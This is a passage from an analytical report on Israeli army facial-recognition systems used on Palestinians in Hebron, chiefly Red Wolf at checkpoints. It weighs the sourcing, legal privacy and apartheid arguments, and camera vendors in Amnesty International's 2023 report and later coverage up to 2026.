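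Nothing in these accounts shows that the photograph entered Blue Wolf. The timing of the video's release and the use of a phone suggested a connection, but nobody describes the soldiers recording the children's identity numbers, which they would have needed for a Blue Wolf "match". The army also routinely took such pictures before it had the app. The Independent's *Israeli soldiers filmed waking Palestinian children in middle of the night* describes a raid in Hebron, years earlier, in which soldiers questioned boys as young as nine about stone-throwing and photographed them. In 2015, B'Tselem documented mapping raids in which soldiers sometimes recorded residents on camera. The officer may have uploaded the picture later, but the simpler explanation is that he was continuing the army's earlier practice of photographing residents.

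Goodfriend lists troops pulling children out of bed "near Nablus" among the disruptions Blue Wolf caused. Her source is an article from the day B'Tselem released its video, so she is probably describing the Hebron raid and naming the wrong city. She also cites a June 2022 report of troops going door to door to photograph residents of villages around Hebron. If that report is right, soldiers were photographing people at home on a large scale a year after Yadai's order.

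Haaretz states that it is illegal for Israeli soldiers to photograph minors, but does not cite the law. If such a law exists, soldiers probably broke it many times in 2020, since the Post's witnesses said they had photographed children for the database.

### Who checks the army

Roni Pelli, a lawyer with the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, told the Post that the photography in Hebron was "a severe violation of basic rights" and that the army must stop it immediately. Pelli objected in particular to the army rewarding soldiers for photographing as many men, women and children as they could, and contrasted this with other developed countries' limits on facial recognition.

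At the time, Israeli law-enforcement officials wanted to put facial-recognition cameras in public places inside Israel. The proposal met substantial opposition, including from the government's own privacy agency. Palestinians in Hebron, whom the army had not told about the system, had no comparable chance to object. The former intelligence soldier who spoke to the Post said she would not feel comfortable if the authorities used the system in the shopping mall in her home town.

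Between August 2021 and April 2022, when both the Post's article and the quota became public, Israel's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the army's biometric data on Israeli soldiers. The resulting audit, State Comptroller of Israel's *ניהול מידע ביומטרי בצה"ל והגנת הסייבר עליו* (2022), covers the fingerprints, dental images and blood samples that the army takes from recruits so that it can identify them if they are killed. The published summary does not mention Palestinians or facial recognition. The Comptroller withheld parts of the audit, but the units listed as audited deal with recruits, computing and the identification of the dead.

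The auditors found that the army had run no risk surveys or penetration tests on the systems holding soldiers' data since setting them up in 2005 and 2006, and had not updated its general orders on privacy since 1996. Israeli regulations require a high level of security for any biometric database with more than 100,000 records. If Wolf Pack covers virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank, it is far larger than that, although the summary leaves open whether the regulations apply to it. Wolf Pack's security could be better or worse than that of the soldiers' data.

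The Comptroller also found that the privacy agency had carried out no broad inspections of the army's databases, and recommended that the agency settle its powers to supervise them and enforce the rules. The army and the agency had begun drawing up a joint work plan on privacy in 2021. The agency had therefore probably not reviewed Blue Wolf by the spring of 2022. Neither the Post nor Haaretz mentioned a court case about the app in their reports.

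## Red Wolf at the checkpoints and the human-rights case since 2023

At some checkpoints in Hebron, cameras photograph everyone who comes in, and a system called Red Wolf tries to identify them. Soldiers there can add faces to a database without using a phone. Amnesty International described the system in its report *Automated Apartheid*, published on 2 May 2023, and argued that it helps Israel maintain apartheid over Palestinians.

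### How Amnesty gathered its evidence

Amnesty's researchers visited Hebron and East Jerusalem in May and June 2022 and interviewed 21 people, seven of them based in Hebron. They mapped cameras street by street in East Jerusalem but photographed only selected equipment in Hebron, because Amnesty feared for their safety.

Amnesty obtained its evidence from soldiers through Breaking the Silence, as The Washington Post had. The group supplied testimony from a commander and two officers who had served in early 2022, and Amnesty also used testimonies the group had published earlier. Amnesty cites the Post's article for Wolf Pack. Both Amnesty and the Post keep the soldiers anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the earlier witnesses are the same people. The three from 2022 must be new, since the Post published in November 2021. But Amnesty and the Post probably draw on much the same accounts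 where they agree about the 2020 photography drive.

Amnesty International (2023) said in its press release that it used the soldiers' testimony to corroborate its findings. For how Red Wolf works, the testimony was closer to being the main source, with other evidence corroborating it, because a soldier had seen the screen while residents had seen only the turnstile and the cameras.

Amnesty also cites an instructional video from the Israeli security forces, which the news site Ynet covered in December 2021, as an acknowledgment that the Blue Wolf app exists. The video is stronger evidence of the app's existence than the army's statements to reporters, but it does not establish how the app finds a person's file.

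Amnesty decided at the outset not to approach Israeli officials, citing the risk of leaks and the danger to its researchers. But it wrote to the State of Israel on 19 April 2023, 13 days before publishing its report, and had received no answer when the report came out. It gave the two camera makers it criticised 97 and 67 days. Thirteen days is short for a charge this serious, though more time might not have helped, given how little the army had told the Post and Haaretz.

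### A crossing, step by step

Checkpoint 56 stands where Shuhada Street, in H2, meets the Palestinian-run part of the city. Amnesty's researchers saw two turnstiles there and at least 24 cameras on the outside. The best account of what happens inside such a checkpoint is a soldier's testimony to Breaking the Silence (no. 820366).

About ten cameras photograph people as they come in. The software picks out each face and displays it on the soldier's computer. If someone passes often, the computer may already have their identity and show green before they show a card. Otherwise the soldier takes the card and types in the number, and a colour appears. After a security check, the soldier presses a button to open the turnstile. Anyone who walks past the soldier gets stuck at the turnstile and has to come back.

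| Colour | Meaning | What the soldier is supposed to do | How often this soldier saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Cleared | Do the security check, then open the turnstile | Almost always |
| Yellow | Unidentified or unknown | Telephone the division or the District Coordination Office | "Never really" |
| Red | Wanted for arrest | Lock the turnstile and call for someone to collect the person | Never |

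The soldier blamed yellow results on "a computer bug". The soldier turned back people who arrived without an identity card.

Soldiers at the checkpoint also build the database. The soldier said that they "teach" the system and, when asked what that meant, described entering a person's identity number to go with the photograph. This is enrolment rather than training an algorithm. Patrols made the same pairing with Blue Wolf, and the soldier used the same word for it, "matches". At the checkpoint, though, the camera has already taken the picture, and the soldier can add the number later, when the person may already be home.

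In the testimony, the computer recognises a face without help only after a soldier has identified the person. The passage therefore does not support Amnesty's interpretation that soldiers train the algorithm until it can recognise "previously unknown faces without human intervention".

### How much the computer decides

When Amnesty International announced its findings, it said Israel was using Red Wolf to "automate harsh restrictions" on Palestinians' movement. In the report, Amnesty is more cautious, writing that decisions about passage "could be carried out automatically" and that the system "may" refuse entry to someone whose face it does not recognise.

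In the soldier's account, the cameras and the lookup are automatic, but a green result does not open the turnstile. A yellow result is supposed to lead to a telephone call. People whose faces are not in the system can still hand over a card. Residents the software fails to recognise can do the same, so they face a slower check instead of being shut out, as they would be if the checkpoint relied on facial recognition alone.

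Still, having a soldier press the button is a weak safeguard if the soldier always follows the screen. Two activists told Amnesty that residents used to get through Checkpoint 56 because a bored soldier half-recognised them or let something pass, and that they now never know whether they will be dealing with a human or a machine. A soldier who sees a red screen and has a protocol to follow has less room to be lenient. How often soldiers overruled the system's colour code is unknown. This soldier saw almost nothing but green, and so had no occasion to overrule it.

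The most worrying account of a refusal comes from a resident whom Amnesty calls Eyad. He said soldiers can tell people on their way home that their name is not in the database and that they cannot pass. He could equally be describing Red Wolf or the rule, in force since 2015, that admitted only registered residents to the streets near the settlements, which soldiers could enforce with a list of names. Eyad could not see which database the soldiers consulted. Two other residents, Safaa and Hamad, said soldiers had identified them without any papers, which closely matches the soldier's account.

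### Face scanning before 2022

Amnesty writes that witnesses encountered Red Wolf as a new system in 2022, and The Times of Israel reported that the army had used it since that year. But in its footnotes, Amnesty dates testimony 820366, which names Red Wolf, to 2020, and notes that B'Tselem had reported face recognition at checkpoints around H2 in 2019. Amnesty, citing the UN humanitarian office, says six of the 21 staffed checkpoints that year had turnstiles, metal detectors and face recognition.

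Enrolment for the checkpoints also appears to have begun in 2019. Several humanitarian workers and residents told Amnesty that soldiers summoned people living in H2 to Checkpoint 56 more than once that year and took several pictures of each. According to these accounts, those who refused lost access to their homes, and the system later enrolled them anyway without their knowledge. Amnesty does not say how many people refused or how long they were shut out.

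The cameras most likely came first, by 2019, and the phones followed around 2020. An activist in Hebron told Amnesty that they came in that order. The name Red Wolf and the details of how it worked were new to most readers in 2023.

### The link to Wolf Pack

Amnesty is inconsistent about whether Red Wolf shares data with the army's main database. Where it describes the system, it says there is a "high likelihood" of a connection, because Red Wolf brings up information similar to that in Wolf Pack and Blue Wolf. But in the legal chapter, it states as fact that Red Wolf takes data from both and sends data back.

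Red Wolf's list of wanted people probably comes from Wolf Pack, which records whether a person is wanted. The soldier did not say where the colours came from, however, so the link is unconfirmed. Whether Red Wolf sends data back to Wolf Pack matters more to residents. If it does, a patrol in Nablus could use a photograph taken by a turnstile camera in Hebron to identify the same person. Otherwise, the photograph may be useful only at the checkpoints.

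### Privacy and necessity

Amnesty's case rests mainly on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel has ratified. Israel argues that its human-rights treaties do not bind it in the occupied territories. Amnesty points out that the International Court of Justice and the UN committees that monitor the treaties have rejected that argument.

Article 17 of the covenant prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. To be lawful, an interference must be based on clear and public law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The army's position is weak on the first requirement. Amnesty says a surveillance law should set out who may see the data, how long the authorities keep it and how people can challenge its use. The army has not told reporters what law it relies on to photograph people it does not suspect.

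Amnesty says the army watches Palestinians in H2 to protect settlers, and that this security justification is illegitimate because the settlements are illegal. A defender of the army could reply that settlers' unlawful presence does not make it lawful to stab them, and that soldiers and Palestinian passers-by also need protection. The Fourth Geneva Convention lets an occupying power take measures of control and security that the war makes necessary. Amnesty itself accepts that some Israeli policies may have been designed for legitimate security purposes.

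Necessity is a better ground, and the soldier's testimony strengthens it. Under this test, the army may not use a measure if a less intrusive one would do. The soldier could type in a card number and get the same colour without face recognition. The cameras add speed for regular travellers, and perhaps a way to catch someone carrying another person's card. To justify photographing everyone, the army would have to show that borrowed cards are a serious problem, or that the time saved is worth a permanent record of each resident's face. It has not published evidence for either.

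Amnesty considers one-to-many identification disproportionate in every case, so it does not weigh the benefits in this way. Under that rule, even proof that Red Wolf had stopped ten attacks would make no difference. Readers who don't accept the rule can still conclude that the army has not justified Red Wolf.

### Movement and discrimination

Palestinians in H2 had to pass checkpoints long before the cameras could recognise them, so most of the restriction on their movement would remain if the army switched Red Wolf off. For example, the closure of part of Shuhada Street, which face recognition did not cause, turns a walk of 100 to 200 metres into a detour of about 3 kilometres, according to UN figures that Amnesty cites. Amnesty argues that face recognition makes such barriers more permanent and harder to get around. The best evidence that face recognition itself restricted residents' movement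 is the 2019 registration, if they really did have to provide their pictures to go home.

Amnesty also says that surveillance discourages protest. One activist from Youth Against Settlements, a Palestinian group in Hebron, was leading a tour on 11 June 2022 when a soldier scanned his face with a phone. The activist said the soldier then handcuffed him, took him into an abandoned house and threatened to kill him. By this account, the soldier used the phone to identify the activist. The soldier was responsible for the violence, which could also have followed an ID card check.

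The discrimination argument rests on Amnesty's findings that the databases hold data only on Palestinians and that, among H2's residents, only Palestinians have to use these checkpoints, while Jewish settlers take other roads. The obvious justification for this difference is that the law of occupation lets an occupying power treat the people of the occupied territory differently from its own citizens, and sometimes requires it to. Amnesty acknowledges this rule but says it does not cover treatment that is intended to maintain apartheid or that contributes to war crimes, which in its view include the settlements.

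That makes the discrimination argument depend on two larger claims, about apartheid and about the settlements. The privacy argument needs neither of them.

### From surveillance to apartheid

Amnesty defines apartheid as inhuman acts committed to establish and maintain one racial group's domination over another and to oppress that group systematically. The definition therefore turns on purpose as well as on harm. (The "racial group" part is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because Amnesty reads the law as asking how the perpetrators identify the group.)

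Amnesty concluded in a February 2022 report that Israel's treatment of Palestinians amounts to apartheid. *Automated Apartheid* builds on that conclusion. It argues that severe restrictions on movement are among the acts that can make up the crime of apartheid, and that Red Wolf helps maintain the system by helping to enforce such restrictions on Palestinians alone.

The reasoning holds if the 2022 conclusion does. But the interviews in Hebron add evidence about how Israel controls movement and very little about why. Amnesty infers the purpose from the wider pattern, arguing that security cannot explain policies such as road closures that benefit settlements. Evidence of cameras at checkpoints will not persuade someone who thinks security does explain those policies.

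Israel rejects the charge of apartheid and says it restricts Palestinians' movement for security reasons. In a one-line reply to the 2023 report, in The Times of Israel, the army called its operations "necessary", which is the point in dispute, and neither confirmed nor denied that Red Wolf exists.

Others have come closer to Amnesty's view than to Israel's. In March 2022 the UN special rapporteur on the occupied territories concluded that Israel's rule there met the standard of evidence for apartheid. In a July 2024 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found Israel in breach of the treaty article that condemns racial segregation and apartheid, but did not say which of the two it meant. The opinion covered Israel's policies across the territories, so it supports Amnesty's premise about Israeli rule more than its specific claims about Red Wolf.

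### Hikvision and TKH

Amnesty International did not show that the Chinese and Dutch companies mentioned in its announcement supply Red Wolf, but a reader could easily conclude that they do. The announcement said the companies were "implicated in mass surveillance systems", just below a line about Red Wolf in Hebron.

Amnesty documented cameras made by Hikvision, from China, and TKH Security, from the Netherlands, in East Jerusalem, where the Israeli police, not the army, run a surveillance network called Mabat 2000. The network connects at least 1,000 cameras in the Old City and includes face recognition. Researchers from Tampere University in Finland recorded 37 Hikvision cameras in the neighbourhood of Silwan, some belonging to the police and some to settlers. Amnesty found a TKH camera on police equipment near Damascus Gate, the main entrance to the Old City.

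Hikvision advertises several of the models as able to recognise faces without extra software, but Amnesty could not establish that the police had connected them to Mabat 2000. It says only that they are "potentially being used together with facial recognition tools", whereas it sees a "high risk" that TKH's cameras in the Old City are used with Mabat 2000. The presence of Hikvision cameras is weak evidence of a link, because the company's Israeli distributor claims more than 40 percent of the market and its cameras would turn up in almost any survey. The distributor also says that police and security forces all over Israel use its products, which is better evidence, though it comes from marketing.

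Hikvision had not answered Amnesty by publication. TKH's chief executive replied that the company had no direct business relationship with the Israeli security forces and had not dealt with its former Israeli distributor, Mal-Tech, since 28 August 2019. Both statements could be true even if the police were still using a camera that Mal-Tech sold them in 2018. TKH did not answer questions about indirect sales.

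Amnesty formally accuses the companies only of failing to check how buyers might use their products, a narrower charge than its headline suggests. The UN's principles for business require such checks even of companies that sell through distributors. The cameras on the walls and the companies' thin replies support the charge reasonably well, but they don't show who built Red Wolf.

### Since October 2023

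The soldiers whose accounts explain Red Wolf served between 2020 and early 2022, before the war that began in October 2023, and the army may have changed the checks since. On 20 November 2026, Akram-Boshar (2026) wrote in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*, using the present tense, that soldiers use Blue Wolf to scan and catalogue Palestinians at West Bank checkpoints. The article mentions this as background and includes no new testimony about it, so it is only weak evidence of what soldiers do now.

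In November 2023, during the war in Gaza, the UN humanitarian office reported that displaced people there had to show identity cards and undergo what looked like a face scan, according to the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point. The Intercept (2024), citing The New York Times, named the tools as Google Photos and software from Corsight, the start-up that works with Dany Tirza's company. The program sometimes wrongly marked civilians as wanted Hamas militants. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* summarises a Guardian report of 16 November 2026, based on leaked documents and military sources, that the army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for face recognition. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* calls the documents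 "alleged". Akram-Boshar mentions Blue Wolf as another example of the army's face recognition, not as the source of the uploaded pictures. The only connection between the two territories that Amnesty attributes to the army is an older one, a statement on the army's website that parts of the "smart city" system in Hebron came from Gaza.
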